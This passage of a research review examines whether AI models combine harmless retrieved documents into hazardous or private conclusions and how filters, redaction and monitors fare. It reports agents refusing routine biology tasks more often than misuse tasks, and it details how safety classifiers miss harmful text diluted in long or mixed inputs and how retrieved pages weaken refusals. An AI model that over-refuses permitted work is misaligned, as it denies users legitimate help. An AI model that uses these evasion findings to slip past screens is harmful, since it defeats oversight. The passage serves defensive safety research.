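Theory of mind stopped most of the sensitive inferences, but with those two models it also lowered the questioner's success rate on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points. Voting by several agents avoided that loss, and success on harmless tasks was slightly above the step-by-step level for all three models. Having only the list and the question history worked well for GPT-5, barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not help Qwen3-32B, so the benefit of a history depended on whether the model could recognise a pattern in it.

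A stricter measure counts a pair of scenarios as a success only if the defence allowed the harmless conclusion and blocked the sensitive one. The best combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro with several agents voting, succeeded in 61.8% of pairs. Every defence except the simplest was also given a list of the sensitive combinations in advance, which a developer could not supply for undiscovered hazards. *PrivAct* (2026) later reran the scenarios with small defending models trained to protect privacy, which consistently beat the step-by-step baseline on this measure.

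The evidence is weaker that leakage keeps accumulating as agents keep talking. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs and recorded when each protected value first leaked. Of 311 first disclosures through the agents' behaviour, 188 came between the first and third turns and only 69 between the tenth and twentieth. However, the count covers protected values that an agent disclosed, and a reader could still combine several harmless values late in a conversation.

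Limiting each agent separately has the same weakness as limiting each reply separately. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that a chain of agents can leak much more than the limits on each agent would imply.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

TOP-Bench is good evidence that models will combine pieces already in their context, but its cases are synthetic sets, chosen because the pieces fit together. It does not show how often an ordinary search would bring such a set into one context, or whether a model would spot three relevant pages among several hundred.

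The conclusions in these studies are also private facts, as in *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which concerns what an agent's web searches reveal. A private fact often fits in a sentence and follows from common knowledge, whereas a technical hazard might require specialist knowledge, calculations and a choice between sources that disagree. The users in TOP-Bench also don't want the private conclusion, but someone seeking hazardous knowledge would ask for it. That request could help the model find the connection or prompt it to refuse. The 88.6% figure could therefore be too high or too low for technical hazards.

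A comparable technical test could use an invented subject, such as making a fictional pottery glaze, with the facts needed spread across several documents. The test would be harmless to publish, and no model could have learned the answer in training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes a precedent called SynthWorlds, which has two sets of questions with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other about fictional ones. Each answer requires two to six steps. If a model does better on the real set, the difference gives an idea of how much it relied on memory.

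As in a trial with people, some models should receive all the necessary documents at the start, and others should have to search for them. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) notes that when a test scores the whole process at once, a wrong answer could come from a failed search, poor reasoning or bad use of good evidence.

If the test also measured refusals, it would need harmless tasks that look as technical as the harmful ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) compared 61 routine biology tasks with 46 that experts had written to represent misuse. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the misuse tasks, and nearly every agent refused the routine tasks more often. The routine tasks contained more alarming vocabulary. Without the routine tasks for comparison, the agents' refusals of the misuse tasks could have been mistaken for good judgement.

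Comparing a model with human experts would help show whether it had done something difficult. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented methods were enough, and less well on a task that required new reasoning. Combining harmless documents could resemble either kind of task, depending on how far the conclusion goes beyond their contents.

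Success with a fictional glaze would not prove that a model could do the same with a real hazard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on safe substitute tasks does not always predict performance on the real ones. It proposes that researchers measure how similar their tasks are, and show that results on some tasks predict results on others that are about as similar, before extending the findings further. To test whether models can combine harmless results, researchers could begin with fictional subjects and then move to real but harmless technical ones, such as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, using models trained only on text from before Swanson discovered that link.

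## Experiments that separate combination from other effects of retrieval

A model that gives a hazardous answer after retrieving harmless documents may have combined them, recalled the information from training, or become less likely to refuse. The difference matters for filtering because screening the documents together could stop the model from combining them but would not remove what it learned in training.

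### Safe paragraphs and unsafe answers

In April 2025, An and colleagues reported that most of the eleven models they tested, including commercial ones, gave unsafe answers more often when given sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, although 94.7% of the sets were safe. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

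The study does not rule out combination, because two models judged each of the five paragraphs in a set separately. A set counted as unsafe only if both models flagged the same paragraph, so a set that revealed something harmful only in combination would have counted as safe. The 94.7% figure is in effect the pass rate of a per-document filter.

Other results from the same study make combination unlikely to be the main cause. One of the eleven models, Zephyr, had lost its safety training in later development. It gave unsafe answers 38.5% of the time without documents and 36.7% with safe ones. If the documents had supplied missing information, Zephyr's rate should have risen at least as much as the cautious models' rates, because Zephyr was more likely to use that information. Llama-3-8B, which had refused almost everything without documents, became much less safe with them. This difference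 would be expected if the documents mainly weakened refusals, since Zephyr had few to weaken. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the instruction to use only the documents may have reduced Zephyr's unsafe answers.

An and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on memory by asking harmless questions and supplying random paragraphs. A model that used only the documents would have got every answer wrong. Phi-3-Medium got 28.8% right and Llama-2-70B got 21.1%. Llama-3-8B got only 0.3%, yet its unsafe answers had still increased. The researchers suspect that relevant documents lead such a model to treat a topic as acceptable and then draw on its memory to be helpful.

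Some unsafe answers took their content from a document. One was a misleading speech in favour of climate change denial, based on a page about why people deny climate change and how to reply to them. This harmful use required only one document.

More paragraphs generally meant more unsafe answers, which would be consistent with combination if the extra paragraphs contained more pieces of the hazardous knowledge. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question with an agent that searched Wikipedia. One version ran a single search and retrieved one document, while another ran four searches and retrieved ten documents each time. Refusals fell noticeably with the single document and only slightly further with the larger retrieval, so most of the drop cannot have come from combining documents.

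Yu and colleagues then improved the agent's search queries. On a separate fact-checking test, the share of relevant documents it found rose from 16.8% to 49.7%. The agent often scored slightly safer after this change, whereas it should have become more dangerous if it had been assembling harmful answers from documents. I would treat this result cautiously, because the harmful requests came from general safety tests and nobody had checked whether their answers were spread over several pages.

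### Related articles without the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench*, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser published in September 2026, comes closer to a direct test. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related articles, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
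| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Gemma's accuracy was two thirds lower with related articles than with none, and Llama's and Ministral's also fell. If small models could easily assemble answers from a few articles on a subject, their accuracy should have risen. Phi and Qwen did improve, by 2.3 and 1.4 points, or about eight and five questions, in a single run of the benchmark.

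The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so these drops in accuracy do not mean that the models had lost any knowledge. Refusals on the ground that the documents lacked the information were more common with related articles, and more common still with random ones. Some models also refused for safety reasons even when a document contained the answer. In that condition, Phi answered 91.9% of harmless questions correctly but only 41.0% of harmful ones, while Qwen scored about 82% on both.

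Related articles can also make a model more likely to answer harmful questions without adding much to its knowledge. Qwen gave more harmful responses with related articles than with no documents, as judged by a vote of three safety classifiers, although its accuracy barely changed. In one case, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related articles, it responded that they lacked the information but answered anyway, whereas with random articles it gave the same caveat and stopped. Gemma, Llama and Ministral showed no such increase in harmful responses.

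The benchmark is reasonable evidence against easy assembly, but the models had little to assemble because Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not choose related articles that together implied the answer. Some questions, such as one about what a particular book describes, could not have been answered that way. The equivalent in the Eastmere example would be giving the supplier three ordinary pages about Harrow Castings instead of the lease listing, the hiring notice and the freight notice.

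The models were also far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Each model received a fixed set of articles, whereas a search agent can identify missing information and search for it. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that, on scientific questions requiring several steps, repeated search can work better than giving a model ideal evidence all at once. A strong agent might therefore succeed where these five models failed, even with the same encyclopedia.

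### Pages that argue against the request

In the AgentREVEAL experiments, published in May 2026, Nawal and colleagues gave eight open models one web page per harmful request. The models could not combine one page with another, so the experiments are useful for measuring the other effects of retrieval. The researchers matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and sorted the pages by whether they opposed the harmful act, were neutral or helped with it. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

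| What the model read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| Neutral page | 2.71 |
| Page directly enabling the act | 2.91 |
| Opposing page on an unrelated subject | 1.70 |

Pages that warned against an act raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, a relative increase of 25%. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable for five.

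Unrelated pages did not have this effect, so the subject of the page mattered more than the presence of extra text. Commercial models showed the same pattern, but it was weak in the most cautious ones. The increase was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models.

Nawal and colleagues attribute the harmful content to the models rather than the pages. They tested two Qwen models on 100 requests each, focusing on cases where an opposing page had raised the score. Nearly nine tenths of the three-word phrases in the responses did not appear on the page, but this is weak evidence because a paraphrase also shares few phrases with its source. For a better comparison, they used an "unlocked" version of each model, which had its tendency to refuse removed and was given no page. For the larger model, the response's wording was closer to the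 unlocked version's answer than to the page in 10 of the 11 cases compared.

The evidence for memory is less tidy in the smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Opposing pages raised its score on about 7 of the 45 requests that the unlocked version could answer harmfully, and on 19 of the 55 that it could not. The researchers explain that scores for the first group were already high without a page, leaving less room for an increase. That is plausible, but it leaves 19 responses whose harmful content has no obvious source in the model's memory. (The published counts also conflict, because the comparison of wording uses 14 cases from the first group.)

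The evidence for weakened refusal is more direct. In 50 cases per model where an opposing page had increased harm, the researchers estimated the probability that the response would open with a refusal, judging by its first word or word fragment. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

- 83% with no page;
- 18% with the opposing page;
- 65% with the same page after a model had replaced its subject-specific terms with neutral ones but kept its warnings;
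- 77% with an unrelated page of similar length.

Selecting cases where the page had an effect exaggerates the drop from 83% to 18%, but it does not explain why removing a few terms brings most of the refusals back.

The order of events also affected the score. The average across all types of page was 2.66 when a model fetched a page in response to a harmful request, and 2.44 when it fetched the same page at the user's harmless request and then received the harmful one. The model had the same information in both cases, so combination cannot explain the difference. Nawal and colleagues suggest that models become less likely to refuse a request once they have begun to act on it.

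A single retrieved page can still combine with what the model learned in training, if it supplies a missing piece. For example, a model that had learned about the Eastmere lease listing and hiring freeze in training would need only the freight notice to infer that the plant was likely to close. A screen would then have to rely on the draft answer, because the only retrieved document would be harmless. None of these experiments separates this mixed case from simple recall.

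### Models that never learned the material

Removing the relevant knowledge from a model's training data helps rule out memory as an explanation for its correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology without supporting passages, so memory is unlikely to explain their good results when a passage contained the answer.

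The experiment with passages tested lookup rather than the combination of documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each question from the abstract of one biology paper, with instructions to make the answer trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the compositional depth was one. The abstracts came from the collection that had supplied the keywords for the training-data filter, so a similar filter at the retrieval stage would presumably have flagged many of them.

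O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could benefit from the model's ability to use supplied passages. The company could train the model without hazardous knowledge, then connect it to a restricted database only when serving trusted users. But other users' models might still assemble some of the same knowledge from harmless pages on the open web.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that after unlearning, models often could not use the erased facts even when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers considered this a defect, because users expect a model to use what they give it, and modified several unlearning methods to restore the ability. A developer worried about hazardous retrieval might prefer to leave the defect in place, at least if nobody else could retrain the model.

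Later work on keeping knowledge out of models has mostly measured other things. Glarou and Jaggi tested relearning but did not check whether a model could use the missing knowledge in context. *Beyond Data Filtering* acknowledges the problem but tested the removal of Spanish and of biology articles from Wikipedia.

Models trained on filtered data would suit an experiment on combination. If such a model answered correctly from passages that imply the answer only when read together, its success would be hard to attribute to memory. Failure would be more ambiguous, because the filter might also have removed background knowledge needed to connect the passages.

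The researchers would also have to check that the filter had worked. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. One such model could produce basic French when given suitable prompts. Unwanted material often appears inside ordinary documents, so a filter that removes only whole documents must either leave it in or discard useful text too.

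### Combining facts from the prompt

Fictional material, like that in SynthWorlds, also helps to rule out answers from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) used chains of real facts but replaced the names with invented ones. Each chain appeared in the prompt among 16 decoy chains with the same kinds of relationship. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

In an invented example of the format, the three statements are that Orla Venn's manager is Tam Reddick, that Reddick was born in Colby, and that Colby's river is the Wend. The question is which river runs through the birthplace of Venn's manager, and no single statement gives the answer.

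All three models combined up to three facts correctly at least 94% of the time. At six facts, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the others did no better than guessing. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, accuracy at six facts was between 36% and 71%. Memory and retrieval can evidently support each other, which makes their effects harder to separate in experiments that use real subjects.

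The models were much worse at combining facts from memory than when the facts were in the context. From memory, they combined two facts correctly only 37% to 64% of the time, although they knew every fact individually, and four or more at most 12% of the time. This is a reason to take retrieval seriously as a separate risk, even for a model that has already learned all the facts.

Older and smaller models may struggle to combine information even when they have all the facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B every fact it needed and first checked whether it could answer the component questions. It could in only 21.8% of cases, and in 88.9% of those it still failed to combine the facts correctly. The same model did poorly with related articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, perhaps partly because of a weakness that stronger models do not share.

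Realistic documents are also harder to combine than short statements. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, models often failed to combine scientific evidence even when they had retrieved every document they needed. GPT-5 was more likely to miss some of the evidence, while Mistral models found the documents but often failed to pick out the relevant information.

The *ImplicitHop* result shows that current models can perform the basic operation reliably when the chain is short. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can assemble a technical hazard, because its questions specified which relationships to follow, and following them established each answer with certainty. The Eastmere documents do not explain how they relate to one another, and together they only make closure probable.

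### Facts scattered through training data

Before researchers studied this problem in retrieval, some asked whether a model could piece together a fact that developers had removed from its training data. The best-known experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), used models that are now obsolete. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances between known cities and "City 50337". No statement identified the city, but after training the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without any of the distances in its context.

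The researchers chose known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single nearby city would reveal the location. They also added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, far more than the documents that would normally hint at a dangerous fact. Even then, the method was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complex patterns.

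GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training statements in its context than it did after training on them, and it essentially failed the city task. This does not show that models generally learn better from training than from documents, because the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from training and did not let the model reason step by step about the statements. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the statements in context.

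More recent work shows that models can be poor at combining facts from memory. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about invented people, such as their birth dates and closest friends. The models recalled individual facts with 97% accuracy but failed to answer questions that combined them, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Training on examples of combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in those examples, but not about anyone else.

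The two experiments involve different skills. During training, the model in the city experiment had to find one explanation for thousands of measurements. Karmim and colleagues asked models to connect two separate facts when answering, without intermediate steps. A model that can reason in writing can first write down the friend's name and then look up or recall the birth date, which puts the first fact in its context before it needs the second.

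## Experiments in withholding one piece of a set

If a model can combine harmless documents into a hazardous conclusion, a filter might prevent this by withholding just one of them. Removing the freight notice from the Eastmere set, for example, lowers the estimated chance of closure from 90% to 38%. Withholding a document works only if the reader has nothing else that can replace it. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) measured how often removing one item protects a conclusion when the rest is already public. They had declassification in mind, where reviewers cannot take back what the government has already released.

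### One message with two sets of cuts

*Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) opens with a White House email from January 1987, in which William Cockell of the National Security Council staff reported on a meeting to Colin Powell, then deputy national security adviser. It reports that one official reviewed two copies of the email in June 1994 and hid almost completely different passages in each, so only three lines were missing from both. Blanton (2016), the director of the National Security Archive, told Congress that the reviews were a little over a week apart and that the official attributed the difference to what had been in the news each time. The National Security Archive (2019) pointed out that the official marked both sets of deletions Secret, which meant that releasing them would seriously damage national security.

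One copy showed that a hidden remark had led to a discussion of restructuring Egypt's military debt. The other hid the references to Egypt but included a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. Rollings and Oard added a 1984 *Washington Post* report that Egypt had just let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. They inferred that the officials had discussed how debt relief might help get permission for more such ships.

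The official later released the whole email. In one of the three hidden lines, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, suggested it might be a good time to press Egypt on "a nuclear transit". That confirms the part about the canal. The hidden lines do not mention debt, so the bargain is still an inference.

Withholding the 1984 article would not have protected the secret, even if it had been possible. The Press (1986), a New Zealand newspaper, carried an agency report in July 1986 that Egypt generally barred nuclear-powered ships from the canal, had made an exception that April, and had then asked for a special payment of $500,000. That article might even have been more useful, because it already connected passage through the canal with money.

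Rollings and Oard consider it straightforward to prevent leaks from two copies of one document, since a reviewer can look up the earlier decision. Preventing leaks across different documents is much harder because the reviewer has to search everything already public. Earlier releases can also make withholding pointless. Richelson and colleagues compared two editions of a US European Command directive on reconnaissance. Reviewers had cut over 100 unclassified items from the 1999 edition, the sort of cut that classification by compilation is supposed to justify. However, the cuts included document titles and explanations of terms similar to those they had left in the 1991 edition.

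### Four thousand questions

For their main experiment, Rollings and Oard used HotpotQA, a collection of trivia questions written to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question comes with those two key paragraphs and eight others. They chose 4,000 questions and treated each answer as a secret. One key paragraph served as material awaiting release, which they could edit, and the other nine counted as already public.

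In their illustration, the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. A reader can infer this from the facts that Lemmon was the lead actor in *The Apartment* and that the film won the award for best lead actor. Removing either fact protects the secret if the reader cannot find that fact elsewhere.

Each model first answered with all ten paragraphs available. If the answer was right, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the editable paragraph, which typically had about four, and asked again. A deletion succeeded if it made the answer wrong. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two systems designed for such questions: Beam Retriever, which then held the record on HotpotQA, and a simpler network that HotpotQA's creators had used as a baseline.

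| Model | Correct answers | Some single deletion worked | No single deletion worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| Baseline network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

Deleting a single sentence failed to prevent 58% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 77% of Beam Retriever's. The model might have learned the answer in training, the editable paragraph might have contained two sentences that were each sufficient, or the public paragraphs might have been enough on their own. Deleting the whole paragraph, which Rollings and Oard did not try, would remove both sentences, so a filter that blocks whole pages might do somewhat better.

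The baseline network had no earlier exposure to the Wikipedia content, so its answers could not have come from memory, yet single deletions failed for 85% of the questions it got right. Most of those answers must have come from the paragraphs themselves.

Part of this is a known weakness of HotpotQA. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions whose two key paragraphs are linked by a shared person or thing. The students scored 87 out of 100 with all ten paragraphs, and 82 when one of the key paragraphs was missing. Of 100 such questions the researchers examined, only 27 required both key paragraphs. In another 35, a reader could find the answer by elimination. The answer to one question, for example, is the former name of an animal, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.

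Elimination would be harder on the open web, where thousands of pages are about animals, so removing a key page might protect more there. But the web also repeats facts far more often than ten paragraphs do, so I don't think the 77% figure can serve as an upper or lower bound for web search. A repeat of the experiment could use *MuSiQue* (2021), a collection that chains simple questions so that each step needs the previous answer.

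### Choosing what to remove

Trying every deletion takes little computation with four sentences but a lot with a large collection, so it would help if a model could identify the sentence that mattered. Rollings and Oard asked GPT-4o to name a sentence in the editable paragraph that helped to explain its answer. Deleting that sentence worked in 530 (54%) of the 990 cases where some deletion would have worked. Llama's rate was also 54%. The researchers describe this as no better than random, but that may understate the result, because with about four sentences to choose from, a random pick would do that well only if deleting any of roughly half of them would work. Beam Retriever picked a sentence that worked in 94% of its cases, so the task is feasible for a specialised system.

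A reasoning model had similar trouble in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). Researchers asked several models, including OpenAI's o3, to make the smallest change to a description that would reverse their own prediction about it. On data about people's incomes, the changes reversed the prediction only 36% of the time on average, against 97% when the models could change as much as they liked. More capable models were not clearly better at this, and extra reasoning did not seem to help. People also struggle to predict what a model could infer. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged which texts would let a model infer personal details and did only a little better than chance.

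Rollings and Oard found that another shortcut, deleting a sentence that contained the answer, gave only 34% to 38% of the protection that the best deletions could achieve. Presumably the answer was often in a public paragraph, and the sentence worth deleting was the one that led to it.

The defender may also test deletions on one model while the reader uses another. Among deletions chosen using a different model, those chosen using GPT-4o were the most effective against Beam Retriever. They stopped 285 of the 639 answers that a deletion could stop, or 44.6%, and Beam Retriever could still answer 2,437 of its original 2,722 questions. Deletions chosen using Beam Retriever stopped only 28.9% of the answers that a deletion could stop in GPT-4o, although Beam Retriever was the better of the two at answering. Even when both the defender and the reader used GPT-4o, deletions chosen using one prompt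 stopped between 51% and 69% of the answers that a deletion could stop under another prompt.

### Secrets in a network of facts

In a second experiment, Rollings and Oard used a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a relation between two things, such as an actor and an award. They designated 150 facts as secret, a third of the rest as awaiting release, and the other two thirds as public. They trained three programs to predict missing facts, using only the public facts, so none of the programs could have memorised a secret.

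Each program ranked the true secret among 100 alternatives that were probably false, such as a book having won the acting award. The researchers then looked for the one unreleased fact whose removal would push the secret furthest down the ranking. The 150 secrets divided as follows:

- 21 could be inferred from the public facts alone;
- 46 could not be inferred by any program, even with all the unreleased facts;
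- 35 could be inferred, and no single removal helped;
- 48 became harder to infer for at least one program after a single removal.

Single removals were therefore useless for 56 of the 104 at-risk secrets (54%), even though this experiment set a lower standard for success than the first. A removal only had to make the secret look less likely. Against the strongest program, Bellman-Ford, removals made a difference for just 17 secrets. They lowered its average score for exposing secrets only from 0.395 to 0.383, on a scale where ranking a secret first scores 1, ranking it second scores 1/2, and so on.

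RuleN, the simplest of the three programs and the worst at inferring secrets, chose the best removals against Bellman-Ford. Its removals gave 77% of the possible protection, mainly because it found something to remove for more of the secrets. The researchers then chose 150 new secrets that tended to cluster around the same people and things. For these, RuleN's removals gave only 26% of the possible protection against Bellman-Ford, while those of the third program, GraIL, gave 57%.

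Only 19% of the facts worth removing had the same object as the secret, so a reviewer trying to hide who had won an award would have missed most of them by checking only the other facts about that award.

### Consequences for retrieval filters

A filter that withholds one piece has to block every page that contains it. Suppose five pages mention that freight collections from Mill Road are ending, and the filter blocks each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would block all five only 59% of the time, and the supplier needs to find only one. Someone could also publish another page with the same information later.

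Withholding is easier when the defender controls everything that gets out, but a search filter can't control what other people publish. *MosaicLeaks* tested the easier case with research agents whose web searches could reveal a company's private information. One agent was trained to protect privacy, and names it had seen in the company's files were removed from its searches. Its privacy leakage fell to 2.0%, compared with 17.1% for an agent with ordinary training, and it completed about as many tasks. Removing every name reduced leakage to 1.1%, but task success fell from 57.5% to 52.6%.

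Unlike a declassification reviewer, the operator of a search assistant knows which model will read the pages. The operator can test removals on that model, with the same standing instructions, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change. These tests show only what the assistant infers. If the supplier copies the remaining pages into another model, the operator has to guess what that model will infer. The tests also work only for secrets that the operator can name in advance.

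Knowing the type of secret can make such tests much faster. On a larger graph, GraIL took more than five days to train. A version that learned to predict only one type of relation took about 21 minutes and was roughly as accurate. An operator worried about plant closures could use the same approach.

All of this evidence comes from trivia and from models that are now two years old. In the text experiment, GPT-4o answered more questions than Llama, and single deletions stopped it less often, so they would probably be even less effective against the models of late 2026. Single deletions might work better for technical subjects, because an obscure laboratory result may appear in only one paper, whereas Wikipedia repeats facts about films and famous people in many places.

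### Related work since

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with newer models. The nearest work on text is *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), which tested how well models redact 514 documents under 187 security policies. It listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the original documents, then checked which could still be inferred after redaction. More advanced models hid more of the sensitive statements but still had difficulty preserving the harmless ones. The benchmark covers what a reader can infer from each document, so it does not test whether other public documents would supply the redacted information.

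Erasing a fact from a model's weights can fail in a similar way, because the model may still deduce it from facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such an erasure "superficial". For example, erasing the fact that Ann is Ben's grandmother is superficial if the model can still deduce it from the facts that Ann is Carl's mother and Carl is Ben's father. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the erased fact to find which supporting facts to remove as well. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) provides tests of whether an erased fact survives through chains of inference or under another name.

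## Experiments in screening whole contexts and sessions

A screen that reads a whole context or session can block a hazardous conclusion without having to choose which document to withhold. It must first recognise that harmless documents together support that conclusion, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a screen can do this. The closest experiments use openly harmful requests, harmful tasks divided into steps, and private facts about companies, rather than hazardous knowledge that a model has assembled from documents a filter had already passed.

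### Judging the request and the page together

Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard on the smallest possible context, one request paired with one web page. About half of the pages opposed the harmful act and half enabled it. Across the 577 pairs, Llama Guard's verdicts depended mostly on the request. The full results also include its verdicts on each page alone. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran 488 trivia questions with matching pages.

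| Request | Flagged on the request alone | Flagged on the page alone | Flagged on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Bland summary | 0.0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Trivia question | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When the page was added to a harmful request, the share Llama Guard flagged fell by 11 percentage points. It let through 21.8% of the pairs in which it had flagged the request but not the page, compared with 0.4% of those in which it had flagged both. Adding the bland request to the pages also lowered the share flagged, even among pages that directly enabled the harmful act (from 53.7% for the pages alone to 42.2%).

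A likely reason is that a harmful request states its purpose in a sentence, while a page about a dangerous subject could be meant for a safety officer or a criminal. Developers also train these classifiers almost entirely on short texts, where the purpose is usually plain. Harmless-looking requests are still hard to classify, and the Eastmere case would be harder because its three notices are far less alarming than the pages in this test.

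There were no false alarms on the 488 trivia pairs, so the true rate for such questions is probably below about 0.6%. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about research on sensitive subjects, because a chemist's ordinary questions resemble harmful ones much more than trivia does.

Llama Guard's results on single pages also varied. It flagged 104 of the 281 opposing pages in this experiment, but only 60 of 320 when the researchers used it to filter the whole collection. The difference presumably comes from how they presented the pages to the classifier.

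The researchers also had Llama Guard read each request with the model's finished answer. Among agents that had fetched a page, this reduced the share of at least partly harmful responses from 46.4% to 5.1%. But every request in this test was harmful, so much of the reduction may again have come from Llama Guard reacting to the request rather than the answer. The check also had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25% for these agents, compared with 7% to 9% for models with no page. The false alarms were presumably safe replies to the harmful requests, such as refusals and warnings.

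### Long and mixed inputs

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested safety classifiers on one short harmful passage placed in harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest inputs were about the length of fifty 650-word pages, which a research agent may read in one session.

Across 13 open classifiers, average recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had the smallest drop, from 83.7% to 68.9%. The share of harmless texts they passed hardly changed on average, so the main effect was more missed hazards.

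Most of the loss in recall came from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the text. When the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the passage, recall fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. In six of the classifiers, they also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of a text when classifying it. Attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level as the harmless text grew. Recall also declined when the surrounding text was conversation, code or Chinese.

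Classifiers can also miss harmful text in much shorter mixtures. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 94 hateful passages. With Llama Guard 3 checking the input, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations when the passages were submitted alone, but it produced them in 75.5% of cases when ordinary news text was included. Checking the input in chunks of at most 300 words reduced this to 3.2%. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were only 5.3% for the whole mixed input and 1.1% for chunks, so the weakness varies a good deal between classifiers.

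Chunking also helped in *LongGuard*. The classifier first read the whole text. If it didn't flag the text, it usually read it again in pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if it flagged any piece. F1, scored here from 0 to 100, combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. For the longest texts, the average F1 of six classifiers rose from 40.2 to 79.4. Adjusting the classifiers' attention directly took less computation but helped less.

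These figures probably understate the false alarms that chunking would cause on the open web, because the researchers had removed from the Wikipedia filler every piece that any of several classifiers flagged. A text of 32,768 words contains 64 pieces of 512 words. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one piece in 47% of harmless texts of that length.

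Chunking has a more basic flaw for the aggregation problem. If the Eastmere lease listing, hiring notice and freight notice fall into different chunks, the screen judges them one at a time, as a per-document filter does. Chunking works well for finding one harmful passage in a long text, but not for finding a conclusion that depends on several passages. Reading the whole text keeps the notices together, but each makes up a tiny share of what the classifier reads, and none is alarming by itself.

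A screen might avoid both problems by first extracting the sentences that bear on a possible hazard and then judging that short set as a whole. This would work only if the extraction step kept sentences that look harmless, such as the date a haulier's collections stop.

### Monitoring a session as it unfolds

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested a monitor of this kind and several that read full histories. Their benchmark, published in October, contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents working with users and tools. One part has 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts.

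Each monitor was a language model that gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10 as the session went on. The researchers summarised the scores with AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also reported recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

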